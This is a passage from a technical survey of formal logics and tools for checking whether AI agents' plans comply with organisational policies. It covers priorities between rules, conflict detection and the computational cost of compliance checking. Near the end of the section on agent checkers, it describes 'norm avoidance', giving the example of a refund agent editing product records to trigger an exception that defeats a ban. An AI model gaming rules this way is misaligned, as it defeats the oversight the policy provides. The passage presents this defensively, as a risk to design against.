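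Expressing permission requires a larger change to temporal logic. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) combines "next" and "until" with an "ought" operator for each agent. (STIT stands for "see to it that".) At every step, a model lists the actions open to an agent and marks at least one of them as allowed. The agent ought to bring about φ if every allowed action does so, and may bring it about if some allowed action does. An unlawful collection of medical information therefore does not become permitted because it happened, and the ban stays in force. The logic can also express duties that last until an event, such as paying interest every year until the borrower repays the loan, and actions that create new duties, such as accepting an offer.

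The logic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is valid, but doing so may take a very long time. For a closely related logic without deontic operators, deciding whether any model satisfies a formula is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows as an exponential of an exponential in the formula's length. Checking one given plan is easier.

For organizational policies, a more serious limitation is that the model must already mark which actions are allowed. Deriving those marks from rules with exceptions is the hard part of applying R1, R2 and R5, and the logic does not do it. Also, because at least one action is always allowed, an agent can never have two contradictory duties at the same step. A policy that imposes such duties has no model, so the logic cannot describe these conflicts, where an organization most needs a diagnosis.

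### How much logic ordinary policies need

The Privacy Act is a constructed example, and everyday policies might be simpler. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) tested this on five Asian Institute of Technology policy documents, on topics such as finance, accommodation, grievances and ethics. The software extracted 1,663 sentences from 81 pages and identified 443 rules: 308 obligations, 75 permissions and 60 prohibitions. The researchers then looked for rules that first-order logic cannot express.

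First-order logic can express statements about all individuals of some kind, such as "every student must register before classes begin". Higher-order logic can also express statements about all properties, sets or functions. An automated search checked the text and formulas of all 443 rules for six signs of higher-order content, including quantification over properties and recursive definitions. The first author also read the 92 rules that the software failed to turn into formulas, in case they failed because they needed higher-order logic. Neither check found a rule that needed it. If the 443 rules are treated as a random sample, the true share of rules that need higher-order logic is below 0.67% with 95% confidence. The 92 failures came mostly from long or compound sentences, embedded lists and formatting.

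The software itself was moderately accurate. It used Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open-weight language model, to sort and formalize the rules, and then a fixed procedure to turn the formulas into SHACL, a standard language for constraints on graph data. The main results were:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifying 443 rules as obligation, permission or prohibition | 86.9% correct |
| Producing a well-formed first-order formula | 351 of 443 rules (79.2%) |
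| Producing syntactically valid SHACL | 401 of 443 rules (90.5%) |
| Behaviour of 69 SHACL constraints on test cases | F1 of 0.866 |
| Classifying 200 lease clauses, averaged over the classes | F1 of 0.370, against 0.810 on the university's rules |

F1 combines two rates, the share of the software's answers that are right and the share of right answers that it finds, and its maximum is 1. On the 69 constraints, those rates were 97.7% and 77.8%. The researchers produced the reference answers themselves, so this test is weaker evidence than an independent benchmark. A simple statistical classifier trained on the university's own rules got 90.3% of types correct, more than the language model did, but it was no better than the language model on leases.

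The model identified permissions poorly throughout, misreading 22 of the university's 75 as obligations. On lease contracts its F1 for permissions fell to 0.038, because leases often say that a tenant "shall be entitled to" something, and the model read "shall" as an obligation. A stronger model would probably avoid many of these errors, but they matter for any checker because a permission misread as an obligation produces false violations and removes an exception from the policy.

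The software also had trouble matching its formulas to an organization's vocabulary. On 15 rules from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it chose exactly the right property name for one rule when unrestricted and for 11 when it had to choose from a prepared list.

The audit is good evidence that this university's rules rarely, if ever, require higher-order logic, but it does not show that first-order logic handles their exceptions correctly. The Privacy Act does not quantify over properties or sets, so it would pass the same audit, yet the paradox still arises. Kaewsawee and colleagues base their formulas on standard deontic logic, in which Governatori says the paradox is easy to reproduce.

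In the translation into SHACL, a prohibition becomes a constraint that reports a violation, while a permission becomes an informational message that does not by itself suspend any prohibition. A rule that lets the registrar waive a course prerequisite in cases of documented hardship would therefore leave the prerequisite in force. The software does record when one rule overrides another, but Kaewsawee and colleagues have not built the later layer that would reason with those records. It recorded 12 overrides among the 443 rules in this corpus, which suggests that explicit exceptions are rare, although the evaluation did not measure how many the software missed.

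The audit also leaves open the question of order. The rule about registering before classes becomes a requirement that each student have a "registerBefore" link to something. "Before" is now just part of the link's name, so another program must examine the dates and create the link. The study covers declarative rules and excludes procedural workflows, which temporal logic expresses best.

### What each language expresses

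Some agent checkers use a solver, a program that automatically decides logical and arithmetical conditions, to test a precondition before each tool call. An example is "the amount is at most $500 or a manager has approved". Elkoussy and Perez consider such systems limited in reasoning about the order of several steps. Another approach, defeasible deontic logic, is the basis of Governatori's own method. It represents obligations and permissions explicitly and allows rules to override one another. The table describes the basic form of each approach, and extensions can add some of the missing features.

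| | Temporal logic (LTLf) | First-order formulas over traces | Solver preconditions | Defeasible deontic logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Directly | Directly, and separately for each order or customer | Only if the state records earlier steps | Through the steps at which an obligation is in force |
| Data conditions | Only as ready-made facts such as "large_refund" | Values, arguments and custom tests | Directly, including arithmetic | As facts attached to each step |
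| Deadlines | Events or a fixed number of steps; clock time needs an extension | The same, plus tests on recorded times | Can block a late call but cannot require a future one | Through types of obligation, with time counted in steps |
| Permission | No operator; the author writes it into each prohibition as an exception | No operator; same workaround | Only as a condition for allowing a call | Directly; a permission can override a prohibition |
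| Violation with compensation | With separate formulas for each grade of compliance | The same, and can match each repair to its violation | No; a failed condition only blocks the call | Directly, with ⊗ |

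## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

Writing R2 into the condition of R1 implicitly gave R5 priority over R2. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this by keeping every rule separate and listing which rule prevails over which. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) defines a version with explicit permissions. Under its definitions, a refund for a recalled product on a flagged account is neither provably forbidden nor provably permitted, so a checker that blocks only provably forbidden actions will let it through.

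### Rules and the superiority relation

A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation. A rule has a name, a list of conditions and a conclusion:

r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒_O c

It means that if all the conditions hold, c is normally obligatory. With ⇒_P in place of ⇒_O, c is normally permitted. A condition can be a plain fact, such as "recalled", or an obligation or permission that follows from other rules. Three of the retailer's rules become:

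- **R1:** late ⇒_O ¬refund
- **R2:** recalled ⇒_P refund
- **R5:** flagged ⇒_O ¬refund

The word "normally" is needed because another rule can prevent the conclusion. The superiority relation is a list of rule pairs that determines which rule prevails when two rules with opposite conclusions both apply. The retailer's list has one entry, R2 > R1, which means that R2 prevails over R1. The list need not rank every pair, and this one does not rank R2 against R5. The list must not contain a cycle, because the logic could then derive that an act is both obligatory and forbidden.

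Permissions need their own type of rule. Governatori and colleagues illustrate this with a law that forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If the exception were written as an obligation to turn, it would block the ban, but if it also outranked the ban, every driver at the sign would have to turn. A permission rule blocks the ban without requiring anyone to turn. The logic also has defeaters, which block an opposite conclusion without establishing one.

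### How the logic proves a conclusion

To prove that c is obligatory, the procedure takes four steps:

1. Find an obligation rule for c whose conditions all hold.
2. Collect every rule for the opposite of c, whether it imposes an obligation or grants a permission.
3. Discard each opposing rule that has an unmet condition.
4. Defeat each remaining opponent with an applicable rule for c that the superiority relation ranks above it. Only an obligation rule can defeat a permission.

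The proof fails if any opponent is not defeated. The rule that defeats an opponent in step 4 may differ from the rule found in step 1, so different rules can defeat different opponents.

A proof that c is permitted starts from an applicable permission rule for c. Only a rule imposing an obligation to do the opposite can block the proof, because permission to do something is compatible with permission not to do it. Any applicable rule for c can defeat the blocking rule if it ranks higher. Governatori and colleagues write +∂ when a proof exists and −∂ when the procedure establishes that none does, with a subscript O for obligation or P for permission.

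When the account for the $800 refund has no fraud flag, R5 does not apply. R2 applies because the product is on recall, and R1 applies because the refund is late. Since R2 > R1, R2 defeats R1 and the permission is provable (+∂_P refund). The ban is not provable (−∂_O ¬refund), because R2 opposes R1 and no applicable ban outranks R2. The agent may therefore pay the refund.

For one set of facts, an algorithm finds all such conclusions in time proportional to the size of the theory. A plan checker has to repeat the calculation as the facts change along a trace.

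### Two kinds of permission, and chains of obligations

An act is strongly permitted if the theory can use a permission rule to prove that it is permitted. It is weakly permitted if the theory cannot prove that it is forbidden. Every strongly permitted act is also weakly permitted, but the reverse does not hold. Most of the retailer's refunds are only weakly permitted. For example, if a customer returns an ordinary product after a week, no rule either forbids or permits the refund.

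The difference matters when one rule depends on a permission that another rule grants. In this logic, only a strong permission satisfies such a condition, so an illegal collection of personal data cannot create the permission that the third section of the Privacy Act depends on, and the paradox does not arise.

The symbol ⊗ adds compensation. If the retailer treats the report to finance as making amends for a missing approval, R3 and R4 become one rule:

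large_refund ⇒_O approved ⊗ report

The report becomes obligatory only if the theory proves the obligation to get approval and the facts do not include an approval. These definitions do not account for time, so applied literally, they would make the report obligatory as soon as the look-up shows $800 and no approval. A checker has to wait for the deadline of the first obligation, here the refund, before it moves to the next obligation in the chain.

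Exceptions and chains interact. Governatori and colleagues encode part of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 as a ban on credit activities followed by a penalty:

- **r₁:** ⇒_O ¬credit_activity ⊗ civil_penalty
- **r₂:** licence ⇒_P credit_activity, with r₂ > r₁

A lender without a licence violates the ban and owes the penalty. For a licensed lender, r₂ defeats the ban, so there is no obligation to violate and the penalty never comes into force.

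### A refund that is neither banned nor permitted

Now suppose the customer's account has a fraud flag. R1, R2 and R5 all apply, and the superiority relation still contains only R2 > R1.

| Conclusion to prove | Applicable rules for it | Applicable rules against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding is permitted | R2 | R1, which R2 defeats, and R5, which nothing defeats | No proof |
| Refunding is forbidden | R1 and R5 | R2, which neither R1 nor R5 outranks | No proof |

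The procedure establishes −∂_P refund, so the refund is not strongly permitted, and −∂_O ¬refund, so the ban is not proved and the refund is weakly permitted. Two conflicting obligations can block each other in the same way. In another example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another obliges them to enter in an emergency. Without a priority between the rules, the theory proves neither obligation, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted.

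The logic is sceptical, meaning that it draws no conclusion when conflicting rules are evenly matched. That suits a tool that advises a lawyer, who can read the two rules and decide. A program that releases money needs more care, because if it blocks only proven violations, it sends $800 to an account that the retailer suspects of fraud.

A checker that looks only for proven violations also makes no use of the entry R2 > R1. If the retailer deleted it, R2 would still oppose R1, no ban would outrank R2, and the late refund would still go through. The entry affects only whether the permission can be proved. Such a checker therefore lets any applicable permission override a conflicting ban unless the retailer has ranked the ban higher.

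### Passing, blocking or asking a person

The retailer could require a strong permission for every refund. This would stop the payment to the flagged account, but it would also stop ordinary refunds, because no rule permits them. The retailer would have to add a general permission for refunds and rank R1 and R5 above it.

A more precise checker tries to prove both that the refund is permitted and that it is banned. It passes the refund if it can prove the permission and blocks it if it can prove the ban. If it can prove neither, it looks at which rules apply. If no rule on refunds applies, it follows the organization's default. If some applicable rules permit the refund and others ban it, the checker has found an unresolved conflict.

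Passing the refund in that last case risks money the retailer may never recover. Blocking it may withhold money the retailer owes to a customer with a defective product, but the retailer can still pay later. Blocking is therefore the better temporary response. Making it permanent would amount to ranking R5 above R2, and nobody at the retailer has made that decision.

The checker should hold the refund and ask someone with authority over both rules. If the answer applies to all such cases, the retailer can add R5 > R2 or R2 > R5 to the list so that the question doesn't come up again. If it applies only to this customer, the retailer should record it as a fact about this order, because a priority would also settle later cases without anyone being asked.

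The customer need not always wait. The logic has a second chain symbol, ⊙, for permissions in order of preference. The retailer could write R2 as

recalled ⇒_P refund ⊙ replacement

The agent gains permission to send a replacement when its permission to refund is refuted. R5 refutes the refund permission when the account is flagged, so the agent could offer the replacement immediately while a person considers the refund.

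The language model itself is unreliable at deciding when to ask. *ConInstruct* (2025) gave six models instructions that contradicted one another. The models, especially the proprietary ones, were good at detecting the contradictions when asked to look for them, but mostly failed to mention the conflict across 3,600 responses to such instructions. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested whether models obey a stated order of priority between instructions. Even with only two priority levels, no model followed the order in at least 95% of its usable replies, and few replies mentioned the conflict.

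*Position, Role or Label?* also reports that, in tasks with tools and file writing, a policy placed first in the system prompt prevailed less often than the same words in a user's message. This was true in all 26 combinations of model and mode. An organization should therefore keep its priorities in the checker, where a program applies them the same way every time, rather than rely on the system prompt to protect them.

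### Other ways to write the same exceptions

Most software for controlling agents has no superiority relation, so policy authors express exceptions in other ways, such as adding each one to the condition of the general rule, as in the temporal formula for R1. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) discusses a telecommunications rule that forbids a supplier from closing a complaint unless the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with one of three other clauses. A language model wrote the ban with four negated conditions, one for each exception. Horner and colleagues marked this as a mistake because a plain ban and four separate permissions already have the right effect. The longer version also works, but policy authors have to edit the ban every time they add an exception.

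The access-control language Cedar resolves every conflict by letting "forbid" rules override "permit" rules. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) explains that Cedar grants a request exactly when at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. Translating the retailer's policy directly therefore gives the wrong result even without a fraud flag. R1 becomes a "forbid" and R2 a "permit", so R1 blocks the late refund that R2 should allow. The policy's author has to add "unless the product is on recall" to R1. Cedar also denies anything that no rule permits, so ordinary refunds need their own "permit" rule.

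Datalog, a language for deriving facts from rules, is more flexible. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use it to derive "Allow" and "Deny" for each proposed action. "Deny" overrides "Allow", and the organization chooses a default for actions that receive neither. But a rule can also contain a negated condition, so the author can define exemptions separately (":-" means "if"):

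- `Exempt(a) :- Recalled(a).`
- `Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Late(a), not Exempt(a).`

The negation must be stratified, meaning that the program works in layers and derives all exemptions before any rule relies on the absence of one. An author can add exemptions later without changing the ban, which comes close to a superiority relation. But R5 has no exemption clause, so it prevails over R2, as in Cedar.

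The last approach gives a solver every rule as a hard constraint. He et al. require every policy formula to hold on every trace of a plan, so no formula can take priority over another. Bans alone don't conflict, because a plan can satisfy them all by doing nothing. But a duty to act can conflict with a ban, and then no plan passes.

### Adding a sixth rule

Suppose the retailer adds a sixth rule, **R6**, which requires it to refund any order on which a consumer tribunal has ruled in the customer's favour. R6 overrides R1 and R5.

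In defeasible deontic logic, the author adds R6, "tribunal ⇒_O refund", and the priorities R6 > R1 and R6 > R5, leaving the old rules unchanged. If a tribunal orders a late refund to a flagged account, R6 defeats both bans and the duty to refund can be proved. R6 also resolves the earlier stalemate on any order with a tribunal ruling, because R2 can start the proof of a permission and R6 can defeat R5, which would otherwise block it.

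The other methods require changes to existing rules, and they fail differently if the author forgets one of those changes. The last column shows what happens if the author overlooks that R6 takes priority over R5 and a tribunal then orders a refund to a flagged account.

| Method | Recalled product, flagged account | Work needed to add R6 | If the author overlooks R6 > R5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | Neither ban nor permission | One rule and two priorities | Neither duty nor ban; a checker for proven violations accepts any plan |
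| Hard constraints with exceptions in their conditions | Refund banned | One constraint, and edits to R1 and R5 | No plan complies, not even one that does nothing |
| Cedar | Refund denied | One "permit", and edits to both "forbid" rules; no way to require the refund | Refund denied without a warning |
| Datalog with exemptions | Refund denied | One more exemption from R1, and an exemption clause for R5; the monitor can allow the refund but not require it | Refund denied without a warning |

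Hard constraints make this mistake easiest to notice, because every plan for such an order fails, but those failures don't reveal that R2 and R5 conflict. Cedar's rule is a good safeguard for access to data, where a wrong refusal usually does less harm than a wrong disclosure. It works badly for duties, because a retailer that ignores a tribunal breaks the law even if refusing seemed cautious.

### When no action complies

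Sometimes rules really do conflict and nobody can resolve the conflict in time. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) presents a logic that represents what an agent believes (hence "doxastic") and allows an act to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Each norm has a weight, and the chosen decision is the one whose violations have the lowest total weight.

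In the paper's main example, an autonomous car must move right if an emergency vehicle approaches (weight 1) and must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). An emergency vehicle is approaching from behind. If a cyclist is there, moving right breaks the rule with weight 2 and staying breaks the rule with weight 1, so the car should stay. If there is no cyclist, moving right breaks neither rule, so the car should move. If it is unclear whether a cyclist is there, the method assumes the worst case and the car stays, even though moving would have been better if the lane was clear.

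Engesser and Ciabattoni remove this mismatch by writing the norms in terms of beliefs. The car must not move right if it cannot rule out a cyclist, and is required to move right only if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. The two conditions cannot both hold, so neither norm needs priority over the other. The retailer could rewrite R5 the same way, to ban refunds unless the agent has ruled out a fraud flag. A plan could then no longer satisfy R5 by never reading the flag.

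If every norm depends only on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are true, finding the best decision reduces to weighted partial MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying all mandatory constraints while maximizing the total weight of the satisfied optional constraints. Mature solvers exist for this problem.

Weights can imitate priorities, as Engesser and Ciabattoni point out, but the imitation is fragile because weights add up. Suppose R1 and R5 have weight 2 each and R6 has weight 3, and a tribunal orders a late refund to a flagged account. Paying breaks R1 and R5, for a total weight of 4. Refusing breaks only R6, with weight 3, so the agent refuses, although R6 is meant to override both bans. A superiority relation avoids this because R6 defeats each ban separately. To get the same result from weights, the retailer would have to make R6 heavier than the combined weight of all the bans it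 might conflict with at once, and check again after adding a new ban. Weights also do not fit permissions such as R2, because a weight counts only when a rule is violated and nobody can violate a permission.

A car has to act within seconds, so a method that always returns a decision is worth these risks, but a refund can usually wait for an employee. Minimizing violations makes sense for the retailer's agent only when delay would break a rule, for instance if the tribunal's deadline expires tonight. Even then, someone at the retailer should have approved the weights beforehand.

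### Finding conflicts before deployment

Some conflicts are visible in the policy text without any customer data, such as when one department's policy allows agents to email invoices and another's forbids it. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) includes scripts that search for such conflicts in policies for generative AI. The scripts compare the topics of two policies and report a severe conflict if one policy allows content in a reply that the other forbids. They also report policies that prescribe different responses to the same topic, such as an informative answer and a refusal.

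The conflict between R2 and R5 is harder to spot because one concerns recalls and the other fraud flags, so they conflict only when an order involves both. The retailer can find and resolve such conflicts in three steps. First, a program lists every pair of rules that have opposite conclusions and no priority between them. In the original policy, R2 and R5 are the only such pair, since R1 and R2 have a priority between them and R1 and R5 agree. Next, a solver checks whether both rules' conditions can hold at once and, if so, produces an example, here an order for a recalled product from a flagged account. Finally, the person responsible for the policy decides which rule should take priority.

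The solver step removes false alarms. A permission for refunds below $100 and a ban on refunds above $500 have opposite conclusions, but no refund can meet both conditions. Replaying last year's orders through the rules would also find conflicts and show how often each occurs, but it would miss any combination that has not happened yet.

Existing tools offer parts of this procedure. The policy language AOPL, which Gelfond and Lobo designed in 2008, has a formal consistency test. According to *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), a policy passes if its rules yield at least one coherent set of conclusions in every possible state. AOPL distinguishes strict rules from defeasible ones, which may have exceptions. If the retailer wrote R2 and R5 as strict rules, the policy would fail the test in any state with a recalled product and a flagged account.

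Cedar's compiler turns policies into formulas, which a solver can use to search all possible requests. AutoCedar, by Vatsa and colleagues, uses the compiler to look for contradictions while a reviewer is still approving the meaning of each requirement. It returns contradictory requirements for review so that Cedar's precedence rule doesn't hide them. But the check only reports a way of gaining access if no request can ever satisfy it. A recalled product on an *unflagged* account satisfies both R2 and R5, so the check would raise no alarm. If the reviewer accepts R5 as a restriction on all refunds, R5 prevails where the two conflict. To find the conflict, the retailer would have to use the compiler to check whether any request falls under both rules.

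All these methods depend on how the rule writer names things. In the logic of Governatori and colleagues, two rules conflict only if one conclusion is the exact negation of the other. An agent cannot fulfill both a duty to refund within 24 hours and a duty to hold suspicious payments for 48 hours, but no program will detect the conflict unless someone has specified that a payment on hold is not a refund.

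### Priorities in recent agent checkers

Few of the agent systems published in 2025 and 2026 let policy authors rank individual rules. AgenticRei, a prototype by Joshi and colleagues, does so most clearly. In one example, an organization's policy forbids agents to export regulated datasets but permits agents with a credential from a named compliance authority to do so. A separate statement gives the permission priority over the ban. Because this statement is part of the policy, a higher authority can control who may change it.

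AgenticRei also has dispensations, which release an agent from a duty. For instance, a bank's agent must report certain large payments to the authorities unless the customer belongs to an exempt class. Governatori and colleagues would write this exemption as a permission not to report. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their policy language lacks a check for conflicts before deployment. They point to analyses based on Belnap logic, in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither. The value "both" would describe the refund to the flagged account better than the pair of failed proofs.

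Waldner and colleagues use defeasible deontic logic, including its superiority relation, to constrain a robot arm's planner. They can also rank obligations and intentions as whole categories, with obligations taking priority in a "social" agent and intentions in a "deviant" one. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* builds on AOPL, which lets a policy author state a preference between two defeasible rules. *LOGicalThought* (2025) uses a language model to translate guidelines into rules with explicit "overrides" statements for a logic engine, but the system answers questions about the guidelines and does not control an agent's tools.

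The other systems either fix the outcome in advance or have no such mechanism. Palumbo and colleagues and Vatsa and colleagues both let "deny" override "allow". Joshi and colleagues report that Progent, AgentSpec and PCAS cannot express priorities between rules the way AgenticRei does. *From Alignment to Access Control* says that Rego has a setting that lets either denials or permissions prevail, but Joshi and colleagues say the result depends on the order in which the engine loads its policies. *From Alignment to Access Control* also describes systems that settle conflicts by a vote among agents, by asking a language model, or by choosing the policy whose wording is closest to the request. Choosing by wording makes the result partly random, which a retailer would find hard to defend to a customer.

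An agent can also exploit priorities between rules. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies agents that learn by trial and error under the supervision of software advisors, which weigh arguments for and against applying a norm in a given situation. Alcaraz identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms much as other agents game their rewards. One form is to create the circumstance that defeats a norm. If the refund agent can edit product records, it can mark a coat as recalled, and R2 will then defeat R1 as the retailer specified. The proof would be valid even though the refund was improper. The retailer can prevent this by taking the recall status from a record that the agent's tools cannot change.

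## The cost of checking every possible execution

Working out which obligations hold in a single state takes little time, even when the rules have exceptions and priorities. But plan verification needs this calculation for every state on every trace, and a short plan can have millions of traces. The form of the plan and of the rules determines whether a checker can avoid going through every trace.

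### How Regorous checks a process

Regorous goes through every trace. Its inputs are a process model with annotated tasks and a set of formal rules, and Governatori describes the procedure as follows:

1. Generate a trace of the process.
2. Take the next task in the trace and update the state with its effects.
3. Send the state to a rule engine, which derives the obligations that come into force at this task.
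4. Add these obligations to those carried over from the previous task.
5. Mark each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending, and check whether the trace compensates for any violation.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the trace ends, then return to step 1 until no traces are left.

If any trace contains a violation without compensation, the process fails the check. Regorous then reports the traces, tasks, rules and obligations involved, so the analyst knows where to repair the model.

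Checking a trace of twenty tasks takes only twenty fast calls to the rule engine. Checking every possible execution takes a long time because there are so many traces.

### How fast traces multiply

A plan with ten independent yes-or-no choices in a row has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible traces, and each further choice doubles the number. The number grows even faster with parallel tasks. Ten of them can run in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, and an eleventh multiplies that by eleven.

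A parallel branch often contains several tasks that must run in a fixed order. *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues, 2019) gives the number of possible orders for *n* parallel branches of *m* tasks each as (*n* × *m*)! / (*m*!)ⁿ. Three branches of two tasks each have 90 possible orders, and adding one task to each branch raises the number to 1,680.

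Real processes reach such sizes. The same paper examines process models that the software company SAP used to customize its business software. They average 16 activities and the largest has 86, but a single model can have as many as 17.6 billion possible executions. At a thousandth of a second each, checking them all would take about 200 days.

The number of traces depends on how the choices are arranged as well as how many there are. If a plan makes ten checks in a row and stops as soon as one fails, it has eleven traces, one for each possible failure and one in which every check passes. It has 1,024 only if it continues after each check, whether the check passes or fails.

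### Why no general shortcut is likely

A cleverer program might answer the question without listing the traces. Complexity theory, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, helps determine when this is likely. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. An exponential function such as 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every fixed power.

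A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Partial compliance is in NP because a single compliant trace proves a "yes" answer. The class coNP is defined the same way for "no" answers. It contains full compliance because a single violating trace proves that a process is not fully compliant. The hardest problems in these classes are called NP-complete and coNP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in both classes.

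Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described as still unsolved on November 28, 2026. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture about algebraic circuits, which compute by addition and multiplication. Researchers have seen that conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

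Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen proved in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard* (2015) that partial compliance is NP-complete and full compliance is coNP-complete. The proof covers structured processes, which have no loops and consist of properly nested sequences, choices and parallel blocks. Of 604 SAP reference models, 406 are structured, and analysts could convert another 78. Each obligation has a trigger that puts it in force, a deadline, and a condition that the process must achieve or maintain. The proof leaves out compensation, so the problem Regorous solves is at least as hard.

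Both proofs work by reduction, which means translating a problem already known to be hard into a question about compliance. For partial compliance, that problem is the Hamiltonian path: given a map of one-way roads between cities, is there a route that visits every city exactly once? The translation has three steps:

1. Create one task for each city and put all the tasks in parallel, so that every possible order of the cities is a trace.
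2. For every pair of cities with no road from the first to the second, add an obligation that the second task must not come immediately after the first.
3. Ask whether any trace complies. A compliant trace only ever moves along existing roads, so it is a route of the required kind.

A fast compliance checker would therefore find such routes quickly, which nobody knows how to do in general.

For full compliance, the known problem is deciding whether a logical formula is a tautology, meaning true for all values of its variables. The process has one choice for each variable, with one branch that makes the variable true and one that makes it false. A final task then triggers an obligation for the formula to hold. Every combination of values occurs on some trace, so the process is fully compliant exactly when the formula is a tautology.

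This second construction resembles an agent's plan. If an agent looks up thirty yes-or-no facts about a customer and then has to satisfy one complicated eligibility rule, there are over a billion possible combinations of answers, even if the agent never runs two calls at once.

### Which feature makes the problem hard

The problem has eight variants, depending on whether there is one obligation or several, whether obligations always apply or only after a trigger, and whether they contain only literals (single facts or their negations, such as "approved" or "not flagged") or formulas that combine several facts. By 2021, researchers had determined the complexity of all eight variants for full compliance and of seven for partial compliance.

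| Obligations | In force | Contents | Full compliance | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Always | Literals | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| One | After a trigger | Literals | Polynomial | Open in 2021 |
| Several | Always | Literals | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Several | After a trigger | Literals | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| One or several | Always or after a trigger (four variants) | Formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

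Checking full compliance with even one obligation that is always in force is coNP-complete if the obligation contains a formula. Checking any number of triggered obligations is manageable if they contain only literals. According to the 2019 paper, this is because one task is enough to make a literal true, so a checker only has to compare the positions of the task that triggers the obligation, the one that fulfils it and the one that brings the deadline. A formula such as "a and b" may need two tasks, and a third may undo the first before the second runs, so the checker needs to know the exact order of events.

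Partial compliance can be hard to check even with literals, because one trace has to satisfy all the obligations. A branch that fulfils one obligation may rule out another, so the checker may have to try many combinations of branches. For full compliance, the checker can check each obligation separately, because one violation on any trace is enough to rule it out.

This helps the retailer, because approving a plan requires full compliance. The harder question arises when the agent repairs a faulty plan and needs to check whether at least one route through it satisfies every rule.

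### A fast method and its restrictions

The polynomial entries for full compliance come from Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*. Their method looks for a violation without generating any traces:

1. Translate each obligation into patterns of task order that would violate it. An achievement obligation fails, for example, if the trigger comes before the deadline and no task in between fulfils the requirement.
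2. Represent the process as a tree, with tasks as leaves and with sequences, choices and parallel blocks as the branching points.
3. For each task that triggers the obligation, remove the alternative branches that would prevent this task from running.
4. Work up the tree from the leaves and record how much of a violating pattern each block can contribute. Discard any result that is strictly worse than another one for the same block.
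5. Report a violation if some block can complete a pattern.

Discarding the worse results in step 4 keeps the number of combinations small. The method excludes formulas, so it doesn't contradict the 2015 result. It also requires a structured process without loops and has no compensation.

A predecessor from 2019 saves time by splitting the process at every choice and then checking the parallel parts without listing their possible orders. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues tested it against Regorous on ten artificial processes. Regorous took 23 seconds on one with 252 executions and 47 seconds on one with 63,504, and the researchers stopped it after ten minutes on each of the other eight. The 2019 method took 132 milliseconds on the largest, which had about 10¹⁰⁷ executions. The comparison somewhat favors the 2019 method because Regorous accepts formulas and compensation, which the 2019 method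 does not. The largest process also contained far more parallel work than a realistic business process would.

Part of the retailer's policy fits these restrictions. R3 needs only literals if the author writes it as "from the look-up until a manager approves, no large refund". R1, with its exception for recalled products, has the trigger "late and not recalled", which is a formula rather than a literal. If one look-up returns both the delivery date and the recall status, the author can avoid the formula by recording the combination as a single fact. If two tools supply the information, the combined fact depends on the results of both calls, and no single task can record it in advance.

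The method does not cover R4, because R4 arises from a violation of R3. If the checker requires full compliance with R3, it can reject any plan that breaks R3 without considering R4. The retailer needs the slower procedure only for violations the agent cannot prevent, where a later report might still make the trace weakly compliant.

### Approximate checks

Another way to save time is to accept some wrong answers. Weber, Governatori and Hoffmann's *Approximate Compliance Checking for Annotated Process Models* describes two polynomial-time checks for processes without loops. Each rule is a clause, a list of alternatives, and at least one of them must be true in every state. A clause can express "no refund, or at most $500, or approved", but not deadlines or compensation.

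Both checks begin by working out which facts are certain at each point in the process. Where alternative branches meet again, only the facts that are certain on all of them remain certain. The checks then use this information in different ways:

- The first check reports a violation if every alternative in a clause is certainly false. All its reports are correct, but it misses some violations. In logical terms it is sound but incomplete.
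- The second check reports a possible violation if no alternative is certainly true. It misses nothing but raises false alarms, so it is complete but unsound.

The two checks differ on a plan that asks a manager about refunds above $500, continues only with approval, and skips this step for smaller refunds. The two branches then meet at a shared call that pays the refund. Every trace complies, so the first check correctly raises no alarm. The second check raises a false alarm because it loses the connection between the amount and the approval where the branches meet. It can then establish neither that the amount is at most $500 nor that a manager has approved.

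Of the two checks, only the second can justify letting a program pay out money, and only if it finds no violations. A false alarm leads to a slower exact check, while a missed violation may cost $800. The first check can still reject bad plans quickly, and an exact checker can handle the plans on which the two disagree.

Some older tools take a more dangerous shortcut. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues mention a checker that ignores parallel branching and so cannot establish full compliance. It could approve a plan that breaks a rule only when two calls happen in a particular order.

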